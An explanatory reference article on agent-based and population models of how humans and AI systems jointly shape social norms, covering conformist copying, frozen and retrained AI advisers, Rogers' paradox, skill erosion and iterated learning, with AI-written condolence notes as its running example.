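# Agent-based and population models of how humans and AI shape social norms together

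## Social norms as population models, and the places where AI enters

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group, such as how to greet a colleague, when to tip, and what to write to someone whose mother has died. People learn these rules by watching and judging one another, and since the late 1960s social scientists have used mathematical models to study how such behaviours become established, persist and give way to others. AI systems now take part by writing messages, answering questions about what is proper, and ranking or scoring what people do. For example, people are currently settling among themselves whether it is acceptable to send a condolence note that an AI system wrote, and this case involves most of what the models have to account for.

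People are divided over using AI to write to others, in both opinion and practice. In YouGov's *AI Usage*, a US poll from April 2026, 20% of respondents had used AI to write an email to someone, 23% had not but would consider it, and 52% would not consider it. Disapproval is strongest when the message involves feelings. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 UK participants, in which people who used AI for personal messages came across as less caring, less authentic and lazier. Cardon, in USC Marshall's *Quoted*, reports that employees tolerate routine AI-written emails but judge AI use in sympathy emails harshly. These judgements depend on knowing that AI was used. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan showed AI-generated messages to more than 1,300 US participants, who rated the sender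 lower when they knew the source. Without that information, most never considered that AI might have written the message, even if they wrote with AI themselves.

The answer is still unsettled. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026) draws a comparison with the printed sympathy card, which people accept even though it is mass-produced. Attitudes to chatbots are already changing. By the end of *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of chatbot use, participants agreed more readily than at the start that people may seek care from chatbots (up 0.45 on the rating scale) or tell them intimate things (up 0.74). A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effects of other changes during those weeks.

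### Conventions and social norms

A convention is a behaviour people follow because others do, where several alternatives would work equally well. Examples include which side of a crowded pavement to walk on and whether to use British or American spelling. Nobody has to punish people who deviate, because failing to coordinate already leaves them worse off. A social norm is a behaviour people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of it or disapprove of breaches. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) distinguishes beliefs about what most people actually do from beliefs about what people should do. Sarah Mathew, an anthropologist, describes the second kind in ASU News' *New research* (2025): "We follow the norm because we think others expect us to do that."

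By this standard, the condolence question concerns a social norm, or one that is forming. The experiments above measure personal disapproval, but a norm also requires people to believe that others share the disapproval, and that belief can be wrong. Gelfand and colleagues list this error under its usual name, pluralistic ignorance.

Most formal models describe conventions, the simpler case. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably because they see both as drawing their value from wide adoption. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, also doesn't distinguish them. In Young's view, the dynamics depend on positive feedback, in which each person has more reason to do something as more people do it, whether to coordinate, avoid sanctions or signal membership. Treating norms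 and conventions alike is a fair simplification for many purposes, but it works less well when what people approve of differs from what they do.

### What a model consists of

Any model of this kind has three parts. The first is a list of variants, which are the competing behaviours, words or rules. In the condolence case, the two variants are writing the note oneself and having AI write it. The second is an account of who meets whom, usually a network in which each link joins two people who can influence each other. The third is an update rule, which determines how individuals revise their behaviour after seeing others. Under one rule, people copy a random acquaintance. Under another, they switch once enough of their acquaintances have switched. Under conformist transmission, they copy the more common variant more often than its share alone would imply.

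A researcher can build two sorts of model from these parts. An agent-based model is a simulation that follows each individual and the rule by which it updates its behaviour. A population model consists of equations for the share of the population that holds each variant. The equations are easier to solve and make it easy to see where a population is heading, but they leave out the pattern of contacts between people. Ye and Zino give the example of wedding rings. Nearly everyone in a given European country wears the ring on the same hand, but the hand differs from country to country, and in the Netherlands between Catholics and Protestants. The share of left-hand wearers across Europe could be the same if everyone chose a hand at random. An agent-based model on a network can reproduce the real pattern, but it has more parameters to set.

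### Stable and unstable equilibria

The standard two-variant example is a coordination game, in which people do best by matching those they meet. Suppose two acquaintances each get a payoff of 1 if both write their own notes, 1 + α if both use AI, and 0 if they differ. Here α is the relative advantage of the newer variant, such as the time it saves. If a share z of the population uses AI, the average payoff is 1 − z for writing the note oneself and (1 + α)z for using AI. Using AI gives the higher payoff when z is above 1/(2 + α), which is 40% when α = 0.5.

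If a tenth of the population reconsiders each week and adopts whichever variant has the higher payoff, the share of AI users rises from 42% to 48% in one week and to 80% in ten. If the share starts at 38% instead, it falls to 34% after one week and 13% after ten. The two populations differ only by four percentage points at the start, but they move toward opposite extremes.

An equilibrium is a state that the model's rule leaves unchanged. This model has three: nobody uses AI, everybody does, or exactly 40% do, in which case both variants do equally well and no one has a reason to switch. The two extremes are stable because small disturbances die out. If a few people try AI in a population where nobody else uses it, they do badly and stop. The equilibrium at 40% is unstable because any small change in either direction grows. Real people also make mistakes and experiment. In a model that includes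 this noise, the population eventually leaves even a stable equilibrium, though it may stay there for a very long time.

The same model can include disapproval, because Ye and Zino show that any two-variant game in which matching beats mismatching behaves like the one above with an adjusted α. If AI users lose a further amount s when they meet someone who writes their own notes, the dividing line becomes (1 + s)/(2 + s + α). With s = 1, it rises from 40% to 57%, which makes the norm harder to overturn. If recipients recognise only one AI-written note in ten, the expected loss shrinks to 0.1 and the line falls back to 42%. The Michigan finding that recipients rarely suspect AI therefore matters for how hard the norm is to overturn.

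The weak point of this treatment is its assumption that the people who disapprove of AI use are exactly those who abstain from it. Employees in Cardon's research were less critical of their own AI use than of their managers'. To account for this, a model would need to track the share of users and the share of disapprovers separately, with an update rule for each. Secret use is a further complication because people cannot copy or be encouraged by behavior they cannot see.

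### Three roles for AI

Three older fields supply the tools for adding AI to population models of social norms. Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas and behaviours vary, spread and compete; evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when successful ones gain followers; statistical physics derives the behaviour of a large collection from simple rules for its members. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) brought AI into the study of cultural evolution, arguing that intelligent machines are changing all three of its basic processes: variation (which behaviours exist), transmission (how people pass them on) and selection (which ones win). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) combined this work with evolutionary game theory and statistical physics, and proposed six research directions, including cooperation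 in mixed populations and the delegation of decisions to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, a review from October 2026, takes up Farrell and colleagues' proposal to regard large AI models as a cultural technology, closer to markets or the printing press than to humanlike minds.

For someone building a model, the practical matter is which part of it AI alters. It can do so in three ways.

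An AI system that participates in a population is one more individual that others meet and observe, with its own update rule. Even a simple system can affect the others. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots acting at random helped people coordinate on a network, and models in which a few unconditional cooperators keep cooperation going among everyone else. But in another model they discuss, individuals became less cooperative when the artificial agents around them were cooperative enough to exploit. Most of this work assumes that the artificial agents act independently, which is doubtful when one company runs thousands of them.

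AI can also be a common source that many people consult, as when thousands of mourners' friends ask a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that produces text, what to write. This changes who meets whom in the model. Ordinarily each person hears from a handful of acquaintances, whose differing quirks partly cancel out. A common source is linked to everybody, so a quirk in its output reaches the whole population at once. Brinkmann and colleagues describe chatbots as cultural models in this sense, meaning that people learn from them as they would from a teacher. Recommender systems, the programs that select what appears in a feed, affect the same part of the model because they determine whom and what people see.

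In the remaining role, AI acts as a judge. It may score a job applicant's letter, moderate a forum, or tell a user who asks that a friend's message was thoughtless. These judgments change the payoff or reputation that a behaviour earns. Brinkmann and colleagues point to feeds that promote morally charged posts because such posts hold attention; users may then overestimate how much others value outrage. Han and colleagues report models in which agents that favour well-reputed partners trigger large-scale cooperation. A judge's influence may therefore be good or bad, depending on what it rewards.

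A single product often plays more than one of these roles. For example, the same chatbot can draft a condolence note for one person and assure another that such notes are normal.

### Frozen and retrained models

It matters a great deal whether the AI changes with the population. A frozen model's output stays fixed while people's behaviour changes, whereas developers update a retrained model on what people now do.

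A small copying model shows the difference. Each week, every person follows the AI's advice with probability w and otherwise copies a random member of the population. If a share z of people now use AI-written notes and a share a of the AI's answers favours them, next week's share of users is (1 − w)z + wa. With w = 0.2 and a frozen AI with a = 0.7, a population that starts at 40% moves to 46% after one week and 67% after ten. It eventually settles at 70%, whatever its starting share.

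With weekly retraining, a depends on z. If the model reproduced the population's shares exactly, a would equal z and the AI would not shift the population in either direction. But exact reproduction is hard to achieve. Suppose the retrained model always gives the majority's answer. Then a share of 40% falls to 32%, then to 26% after the next retraining, and the minority variant eventually dies out. A population starting at 60% goes to 100% by the same process. Retraining creates a feedback loop in which people's behaviour becomes training data, the data shape the model's answers, and the answers shape the behaviour used in the next round of training. Even a small distortion can therefore build up from round to round.

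Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future systems would train on a mixture of human and machine content. They warned of model collapse, in which repeated training on machine-made data narrows the output to very few variants, and suggested that the human share of the mixture may prevent it. People also influence the models by rating answers during training and by choosing one product over another. A retrained model does not change between updates, so the interval between updates is also a parameter.

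### Measuring acceleration, lock-in and diversity

Claims that AI speeds norms up or flattens them can only be tested against definitions that yield numbers.

Acceleration means that a new norm takes over in less time, or with a smaller push, than it would without AI. Measuring it requires comparing two model runs, or two experimental groups, that differ only in whether AI is present. Time could be measured from when the norm reaches 10% of the population to when it reaches 90%, and the push is the smallest starting share from which the norm goes on to win. The two measures can give different results. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, describes spontaneous norm formation as a possibly long phase in which several alternatives compete, followed by a sudden one in which one displaces the rest. If an AI system shortened only the first phase, timing that starts at 10% would miss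 the effect.

Lock-in means that a norm or belief persists, or becomes harder to dislodge, after the reasons for it have gone. Young's example is retirement at 65. US social security originally encouraged people to retire at that age. In the early 1960s a change in the law made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but retirements still clustered at 65 until well into the 1990s. Researchers can measure lock-in by removing the original reason and recording how long the behaviour survives, or how large a push it takes to end it. Persistence alone does not establish lock-in. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned a strategy from machine players and passed it down through later, all-human generations, but they kept it because it still earned more than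 the alternative.

Diversity means that several variants persist side by side. One measure is entropy, which is zero when everyone does the same thing. With two variants, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits. For behaviour that does not fall into categories, such as the wording of the notes, diversity can be measured as the average distance between individuals. Either figure has to be reported with the level at which it was measured, because diversity can differ between levels. Wedding ring customs, for example, have high entropy across Europe but almost none within most countries.

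A norm can stay fixed for a long time and then change quickly. Foot-binding was the norm in rural China for centuries and survived official attempts to abolish it that began in 1665, then disappeared over about thirty years from the 1910s. Young calls this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and the coordination game reproduces it. Suppose AI-written condolences have taken over completely at α = 0.5, and people later come to miss the effort behind a self-written note, so that α falls to −0.3. The dividing line rises to 59%, but the population is still at 100%, so anyone who returns alone to writing their own notes does worse than before. Baronchelli worries that AI develops much faster than norms form, in which case people could be held to a norm that formed around systems no longer in use.

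## Copying other people and copying an AI model

In the previous section's copying model, people who do not follow the AI copy one another at random. A frozen AI then eventually brings the population to its own mix of answers, however few people consult it. But people often give extra weight to what most others do. In a population of such people, an AI with little influence barely changes a norm, while one with enough influence changes it suddenly.

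### The conformist rule

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) illustrates conformist transmission with a newcomer to a society in which 60% of people use chopsticks and the rest use forks. A newcomer who copies a random person has a 60% chance of taking up chopsticks, while a conformist has a higher chance. Across the population, random copying leaves the shares unchanged, while conformist copying increases the chopstick users' share.

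Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the mathematical study of culture, defined the idea in 1985. Modellers now often write it as

f(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the share of the population that holds a variant, f(p) is the probability that a learner adopts it, and a is the strength of conformity. At a = 1 this power formula reduces to f(p) = p, which is random copying. Boyd and Richerson's own formula was p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), with D between 0 and 1. At its strongest, D = 1, it is equivalent to copying the majority of three randomly chosen people, so a variant with a 60% share has a 65% chance of adoption. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformity in mate choice* that Boyd and Richerson's formula covers only a small part of what the verbal definition counts as conformity. The power formula is not capped at 65% and gives the same variant a 69% chance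 at a = 2 and a 77% chance at a = 3.

Each round of copying raises a variant's odds to the power a. A share of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. At a = 2, those odds become 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6, so the share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%, and it passes 99% in the fourth round. At a = 1.1, the same population takes 26 rounds to pass 99%. Kunst and Mesoudi stress that even with weak conformity, whichever variant starts out ahead eventually spreads to the whole population.

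The rule has three equilibria: nobody holds the variant, everybody does, or exactly half do. For a above 1, the two uniform states are stable. If 1% of an otherwise uniform population adopts a new variant and a = 2, only about 0.01% still hold it one round later. The even split is unstable because each round multiplies any small imbalance by about a. With a = 2, a lead of 51 to 49 becomes 52 to 48, and then 54 to 46. A new variant therefore takes over if it starts above one half and disappears if it starts below. For a below 1, learners favour the rarer variant, so the even split is stable and the uniform states are unstable.

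The threshold is exactly one half because the rule ignores payoffs. In the coordination game described earlier, a variant with a payoff advantage could win from a smaller initial share. Under pure conformity, a norm that starts at 45% loses even if everyone would privately find it more convenient. Real people respond to both payoffs and how common a norm is, and their own preferences also affect what they learn.

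The same rule works for more than two variants. In *Modelling cultural evolution*, Jansson (2026) simulates diners who choose among five restaurants based on how many guests each one has. When they choose in proportion to the number of guests, the restaurants fill unevenly, but the most popular one changes over the evening. A single restaurant comes to dominate only when the exponent is above 1. The diners know nothing about the food, so a large majority is weak evidence that its choice is good.

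Conformity removes diversity within a group but preserves differences between groups. In Kunst and Mesoudi's example, immigrants bring a different custom into a population that has settled on one. Conformist copying pushes the old custom back towards 100%, unless there are enough newcomers to make it the minority. With random copying, the mixture persists, and steady migration gradually makes neighbouring groups alike. They also report that most people conform in this strict sense in experiments with an uncertain task. The value of a for any real norm depends on how strongly people conform outside the laboratory, which has to be measured.

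### Adding an AI model to the sources people copy

The following extension is an illustration devised for this reference and not a published result. It puts the conformist rule in place of random copying in the earlier AI model, so that

next p = (1 − m) f(p) + m b

where m is the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation and b is the share of the AI's answers that recommend the variant. The numbers below use a = 2 unless they state another value. They show the mechanism and are not forecasts for any actual norm.

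When a frozen model always recommends a new norm (b = 1) that nobody yet follows, how far the norm spreads depends on m. With m = 0.10, 10% of people adopt it in the first round. A variant with a 10% share gets only about 1% of the conformist copies, so nearly all of the next round's adopters again copy the AI, and the norm's share levels off at 11.5%. With m = 0.20, the share rises from 20% to 25% to 28% in the first three rounds, passes one half in the tenth, and reaches 88% two rounds later.

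The population tips at a weight somewhere between those. At equilibrium, next p equals p, which gives m = p(1 − 2p)/(1 − p). For shares below one half, the right-hand side peaks at 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, when p is about 0.29. If m exceeds this peak, there is no equilibrium where the new norm could get stuck, and its share climbs to 100%. Just above the critical weight, the climb is slow. At m = 0.18, the norm needs 21 rounds to pass one half. Around the tenth round, at 30%, it gains less than one percentage point per round, so someone measuring it then could easily conclude that it had settled.

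The critical weight rises with the strength of conformity, from about 0.03 at a = 1.1 to 0.11 at a = 1.5 and 0.25 at a = 3. So an AI model can overturn a norm most easily where people pay little extra attention to the majority. The critical weight also depends on the AI's consistency. At a = 2, it rises from 0.17 to about 0.27 if only 70% of the AI's answers favour the new norm.

A frozen model can also recommend the old norm (b = 0), as it would if its training ended before the new norm appeared. At m = 0.10, this raises from 0.50 to about 0.565 the share that the new norm needs to win. It also caps the new norm's share at about 0.885, since some people keep taking the AI's outdated advice. A new norm that starts at 55% would reach 83% in three rounds without the AI, but with the AI it drops below one half in the third round and to 16% by the sixth. When m is above 0.17, the new norm cannot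 survive even if everybody follows it at the start, which is a strong form of lock-in because the AI keeps recommending a norm that the whole population had already left.

Retraining removes this effect, provided the variants appear in the model's output in the same proportions as in the population. In that case b = p, and the rule becomes next p = (1 − m) f(p) + m p. The equilibria are the same as without AI, because whenever f(p) = p, next p also equals p. The AI delays the loss of the minority variant but does not prevent it. Each round changes p by only 1 − m times as much as it would without AI, because the people who consult the AI are in effect copying someone at random. When m = 0.5, a variant that starts at 60% takes nine rounds to pass 99%, compared with four without AI.

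If the retrained model outputs only the majority's variant, b is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. This is conformity of unlimited strength, and adding it to human copying speeds up the loss of the minority variant. Under ordinary conformist copying, a 40% minority shrinks to 31%, 16% and 4% over three rounds. With this AI model and m = 0.2, it shrinks to 25%, 8% and 0.6%.

| AI source, at m = 0.10 and a = 2 | Share the new norm needs to win | Where the new norm ends up |
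|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| Frozen, always recommends the new norm | 43.5% | 11.5% or 100% |
| Frozen, always recommends the old norm | 56.5% | 0% or 88.5% |
| Retrained every round, reports true shares | 50% | 0% or 100%, more slowly |
| Retrained every round, reports only the majority | 50% | 0% or 100%, faster |

The timing of an update can also determine which norm wins. Suppose a majority-reporting model still recommends the old norm when the new one has just reached 55%, with m = 0.10. Over the next three rounds, the new norm falls to 54%, then 52%, then 49%. If the developers retrain the model after the first or second round, the new norm still has a majority, so the model switches its recommendation and the new norm wins. If they wait until after the third, the old norm has the majority, so the model keeps recommending it and the new norm dies out.

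### Splitting the reliance, and shifting the advice

The equilibria above depend only on people's average reliance on AI, even though some people ask a chatbot about everything and others never do. Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2024), in *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution*, studied agents who sometimes copy by a conformity rule and sometimes use another source of information. They proved that the steady states depend only on the average reliance on each source if the conformity rule is symmetric, meaning that a learner's chance of adopting a variant depends on the variant's share and not on the learner's current behaviour. The power form is symmetric, so a town in which 17% of people always obey the AI has the same equilibria as a town in which everyone obeys it 17% of the time. The proof also covers retrained models, because it allows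 the other source's answers to change with the population. The result fails when people tend to stick to their current behaviour, and it then matters who the heavy users are. The proof also assumes that everyone observes the whole population, which would not hold if heavy users mostly met one another.

The published model closest to the frozen-AI model is in *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance* (Yang, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), where people who judge for themselves take the place of the AI. These individual learners choose the better of two options with a fixed probability, and social learners copy others. With conformist copying, most of the population always ends up with the better option if the share of social learners is below a critical value. Above that value, the majority can settle on either option, depending on where the population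 started and on chance. When the two options are equally good, the critical share is 1 divided by the slope of the conformity rule at one half, or 50% for a = 2.

Applied to AI, this result means that a frozen model that recommends both variants equally often keeps the population evenly split only if it supplies more than half of all choices. With a smaller share, one variant becomes more common. At m = 0.3, the majority variant settles at about 82%, and the AI's recommendations keep the other at about 18%.

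Yang and colleagues also found that a population's history matters when most people copy. In one example, 80% are social learners, and the merit of an option slowly improves. Its share rises only a little until the merit passes a critical value, and then jumps. If the merit falls back to where it was before the jump, the share stays high. The same happens when a developer gradually changes an AI's advice. With m = 0.2 and a = 2, the share of answers that recommend the new norm must exceed about 88% before the population tips. To bring the old norm back, the developer would have to cut that share below about 12%.

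Individual learners make separate mistakes, which partly cancel in a large group, but people who consult the same AI share its mistakes. Yang and colleagues asked what happens when several learners rely on the same news source, but left the question open.

### When the best behaviour changes

Often one variant is better than the other, and which one is better changes over time. According to Nöbel and colleagues' review, conformity works best when conditions change slowly and copying is easy compared with finding things out. When conditions change fast, conformity can preserve outdated behaviour, but it doesn't always. The review describes an experiment in which researchers changed the rewards for great tits' established way of getting food, and both individual birds and whole populations moved away from it. A few birds discovered the better option, and conformity then helped it to spread.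 The population depended on those few birds, which raises the problem of who will look for better options when copying is easy.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, explored that problem with an imaginary species he called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps investigate for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes less effort. Investigators do equally well however many others investigate, but how well copiers do depends on how many others copy. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they could copy has recently checked the environment, so they get current information with little effort and do better than investigators. When everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, the information becomes outdated, and copiers do worse than investigators would. Selection favours whichever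 strategy does better, so copying spreads until the two do equally well. At that equilibrium, all snerdwumps do exactly as well as they would if copying did not exist, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

In one example, suitable behaviour gains 1, unsuitable behaviour loses 1, and investigating which is suitable reduces the payoff by 0.4. The environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation, after which old information is right only half the time. An investigator's payoff is 0.6, and the first copier's is 0.9. By Rogers' formula, a copier's payoff falls to 0.82 when half the population copies, 0.64 when 80% do, and 0.47 when 90% do. Copying stops spreading at 83%, where its payoff equals the investigator's 0.6.

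The average would be higher, at 0.71, if only half the population copied. The population does not stay at that level, because each further person who switches to copying gains by it while making the information slightly more out of date for everyone else. Making copying easier does not help either, as it only raises the share of copiers at which the advantage runs out. Rogers showed that the conclusion holds for any curve in which the payoff to copying falls steadily from above the investigators' level to below it. His point was that if human culture does make people better off, some feature missing from the model must be responsible, not that culture is useless.

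### Rogers' paradox with an AI model

An AI model trained on human writing could be the missing feature, since it gathers what a whole population knows and makes it available with almost no effort. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) tests this idea in an agent-based model. The model has 1,000 agents and one best behaviour, which changes with a probability of 1% per step, and each change leaves every agent out of date. An agent can investigate for itself, which succeeds with a probability of 0.66, or about 0.63 after a 5% penalty. It can also copy a random agent or ask the AI, neither of which carries a penalty. At the end of each step, the AI's chance of being right is set to the share of agents who are right.

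Agents with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving each step, and the others have an 85% chance. New agents replace those that die and usually inherit a survivor's learning strategy, so successful strategies spread. Collins and colleagues ran each simulation for 200,000 steps and averaged the share of agents with the right behaviour at the end of the run. That share was about 0.58 with individual learning alone, and it was still about 0.58 when copying and using the AI carried no penalty.

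This follows from the payoff argument. The AI in this model is the faithful retrained model from above, so asking it is no better than copying a random person. As more agents ask it, fewer investigate, the population takes longer to notice that the world has changed, and the AI's answers get worse along with everyone else's. Agents keep switching to the AI until asking it is no better than investigating. Collins and colleagues also increased the payoff penalty for copying people or made it less reliable, to give the AI a relative advantage, and the long-run level did not change.

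How far this applies to norms depends on the norm. With a pure convention, there is nothing to discover except what other people do, so the paradox does not apply. It applies better to a changing social norm, such as the one on condolence notes. What bereaved people now find acceptable is a fact about the world, and asking them is awkward and takes effort, while copying one's friends or asking a chatbot is easy. But people's approval shifts in response to what others do, whereas Collins and colleagues model a world that changes by itself. They also assume that one behaviour is best for everyone, though they acknowledge that real societies are far more diverse.

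### Changes that raise the level

Several changes to the simulation made the population better off, and all of them kept fresh information coming in. Steering agents away from a poor AI was not enough. When Collins and colleagues made the AI unavailable whenever an agent could expect to do better by investigating, reliance on it fell sharply, but doing what was sensible for each agent left the population no better off in the long run.

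Checking the AI's answer afterwards did help. In critical social learning, an agent asks the AI first and investigates for itself if the answer turns out to be wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time and investigation succeeds 63% of the time, the two in sequence succeed about 84% of the time. The population then improves, and so does the AI that learns from it. This avoids the paradox because copying no longer replaces investigation. Whenever the world changes, the old answer fails and many agents look for a new one. The gain was smaller in simulations where the world changed with a probability of 10% or 50% per step.

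All of this assumes that people can tell when the advice was wrong. That is reasonable for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a norm. Someone who sends an AI-written condolence note will rarely hear that it gave offence, and so will rarely have a reason to investigate.

Collins and colleagues then varied how often the AI learns from the population, with agents who check its answers. Beyond a certain frequency, more updates added almost nothing, so a developer could save the expense. Updates that came too rarely lowered the population's level, and lowered it more when the world changed faster. A stale AI does harm here by passing on wrong answers, while in the conformist model above it can stop a new norm from spreading even when neither norm is better.

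In other simulations, the AI sometimes learned directly from the world instead of from people, as AI agents do when they run code or carry out experiments. If this learning took little effort and usually succeeded, the population did substantially better, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. If it took little effort but was often wrong, the AI spread errors through the population unless people were already checking. An AI that can learn directly therefore changes the conclusion, because it supplies the new information that people stop producing when they copy. To learn social norms, however, an AI still has to learn from people, because it needs to find out what they currently approve of.

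### When relying on AI weakens people's own learning

All of these simulations assume that people's ability to investigate stays the same. Collins and colleagues dropped this assumption by multiplying an agent's chance of investigating successfully by 0.9 each time the agent learned from the AI. Seven uses reduce that chance from 0.63 to about 0.30. When the AI was the only source to copy, a population of critical learners ended up at a lower level than the same population without the penalty, because checking the AI's answers helps less when agents are less likely to find better ones.

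The population avoided the decline when agents could also learn from other people, at a higher price but with no damage to their own ability. It gradually moved to human sources and kept its high level. In another run, a population that had already sunk to the low level recovered after the AI was phased out. The penalty of 0.9 and the absence of any recovery through practice are both assumptions, and they may exaggerate how quickly skill is lost and how long the loss lasts.

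More recent models treat skill in greater detail. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), each person's skill adapts to whether they use AI, and people imitate others who perform better. Because imitators see performance but not the skill behind it, a highly skilled person may copy a successful AI user and end up worse off. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), whether a population that has taken up AI returns to independent work depends on how past use affects a person's present skill and on the population's starting state. AI-assisted work in this model also becomes less distinctive as more people produce it. This crowding counteracts the positive feedback of the conformist rule by making a common behaviour less rewarding.

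People may stop investigating for themselves even when they all still can. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model in which people's efforts produce both private answers and public knowledge. In the model, AI replaces the private answers without adding to the public knowledge, on which its own accuracy depends. This resembles Rogers' argument, but public knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties can keep the effort up. If so, a norm of doing one's own research would protect the information that everyone else's copying depends on, and it would matter a good deal whether AI use erodes that norm.

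A loss of variety could slow progress even if nobody's skill declines. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) builds on a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which learners imitate the most skilled person they know. Most fall short of that person's skill, but a few exceed it by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies them. If AI makes everyone's attempts more alike, fewer learners surpass the person they imitate, and improvements accumulate more slowly.

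### Choosing among several AI models

People can now choose among many AI models, which may have learned from different people. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation of Collins and colleagues to three AI systems. One learned from the agents who had copied in the previous step, another from those who had investigated, and the third from all agents. When agents who wanted to copy picked a source at random, the long-run share of agents with the right behaviour was 0.578, about the same as in a population that only investigates. When a central program tracked how well each source and strategy was doing and assigned every agent the best one available, the share rose to 0.926.

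It reached that level even though agents could learn only from other agents within five places of them and one of the three AI systems was always out of service. Bhatt and colleagues also proved that this kind of guidance is useful only if the sources differ in quality or cost, and three AI systems trained on the same data would differ little.

Much of the improvement comes from the central program. Rogers' paradox arises because each individual switches to whatever benefits them most, whereas here the program decides for them. It also has access to the current accuracy of every source, which no individual has. The result shows that a population with several AI sources can do much better than 0.58, but not that it would if people chose for themselves.

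Bhatt and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to doubt it. They asked 80 people to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and let them hand any question over to an AI model or a simulated human helper for a fee. Participants got 58% right with no guidance on whom to ask and 61% with suggestions, compared with about 60% in an earlier pilot without helpers. They reached 65% only when a wrong answer obliged them to hand over the next question of the same type. These differences are small, and the pilot had only 20 participants. The AI model was Llama-3-70B, which did worse than the pilot participants on the two easier sets of questions, so part of the task was knowing when not to use it. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so people could simply hand over every question. Choosing a source well remains difficult for questions about norms, where people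 get little feedback on whether the advice was right.

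## Chains of learning that include machines

In the models described so far, copying passes on a behaviour unchanged. In practice, learners usually see a few examples, infer a rule from them and fill the gaps with what they already expect. Someone who has read only one condolence note has to guess what people normally write, and may later write the note that the next person learns from. Researchers call this process, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, iterated learning. An expectation that barely affects any one learner can determine which behaviour the chain ends up with. If some of the learners are AI models, their expectations also affect the outcome, and can affect it more than people's do.

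### Why a chain ends at its learners' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such chains converge to when the learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is how likely it thinks each possibility is before it sees any data, and updates it according to how well each possibility explains the data. Griffiths and Kalish first assumed that learners sample from their beliefs, so a learner who is 70% sure of a variant adopts it 70% of the time. They proved that the chance of finding a variant far down the chain then equals the learners' shared prior for it, whichever variant the first learner used.

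A hypothetical example, which the examples below build on, shows why. Suppose that condolence notes open with either "My condolences" (variant A) or "I'm so sorry" (variant B). Each learner reads one note by the previous learner, decides which opening is customary, and writes a note for the next. In one note out of ten, the writer uses the other opening. Every learner has a prior of 0.9 that A is customary.

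Suppose that in 100 such chains, 90 of the current learners hold A and 10 hold B. The learners who hold A write 81 notes with A and 9 with B, and those who hold B write 1 with A and 9 with B. So 82 of the next learners read A and 18 read B. Reading A raises a learner's odds for A from 9:1 to 81:1, and 81 of those 82 learners adopt A. Reading B lowers the odds to 1:1, and 9 of those 18 adopt A. In total, 90 learners again hold A, so the prior is an equilibrium.

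Chains that start anywhere else also move toward it. The first learner's choice reaches later learners only through a series of notes, any of which may mislead, while the prior affects every learner directly. If the first learner in each chain holds B, A's share is 55% among the second learners, 76% among the third and 89% among the sixth.

More or clearer evidence slows the chain's approach to its end point without changing that end point. When learners have no preference and 10% of notes mislead, the influence of the starting point halves in less than two links. With 1% misleading notes, this takes about 17 links, and with none the chain keeps its first variant for ever. A norm that people pass on accurately can therefore survive for generations even if nobody would favour it from scratch. The starting point's influence also lasts longer for norms with many parts. An analysis listed in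 the *Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography* found that, in a chain passing on n yes-or-no features, this influence fades in a number of generations at most proportional to n log n.

The theorem assumes that each learner has only one teacher and gains nothing by holding one variant rather than the other. Both assumptions matter for norms. Suppose instead that everyone in a large population reads notes by three random people and takes all three to reflect a single custom. Even if nobody has a preference, the opening that started ahead settles at a share of about 83%. Learners treat agreement among the three notes as stronger evidence than it is, so they behave like the conformists described earlier. The starting point then permanently affects the outcome, and lock-in becomes possible.

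### When learners pick the likeliest option

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt whichever option they consider most probable. With these learners, how often each option ends up being adopted is no longer proportional to its prior probability.

Suppose each learner reads one note, and 10% of notes are misleading. A learner with a prior of 0.8 for A adopts whatever it reads, because a single note is enough to outweigh its preference. Misleading notes push the chain toward A and toward B equally often, so A's long-run share is 50%, as if the learners had no preference. Once the prior exceeds 0.9, a note with B is no longer enough to outweigh it, so every learner adopts A and A's share jumps to 100%.

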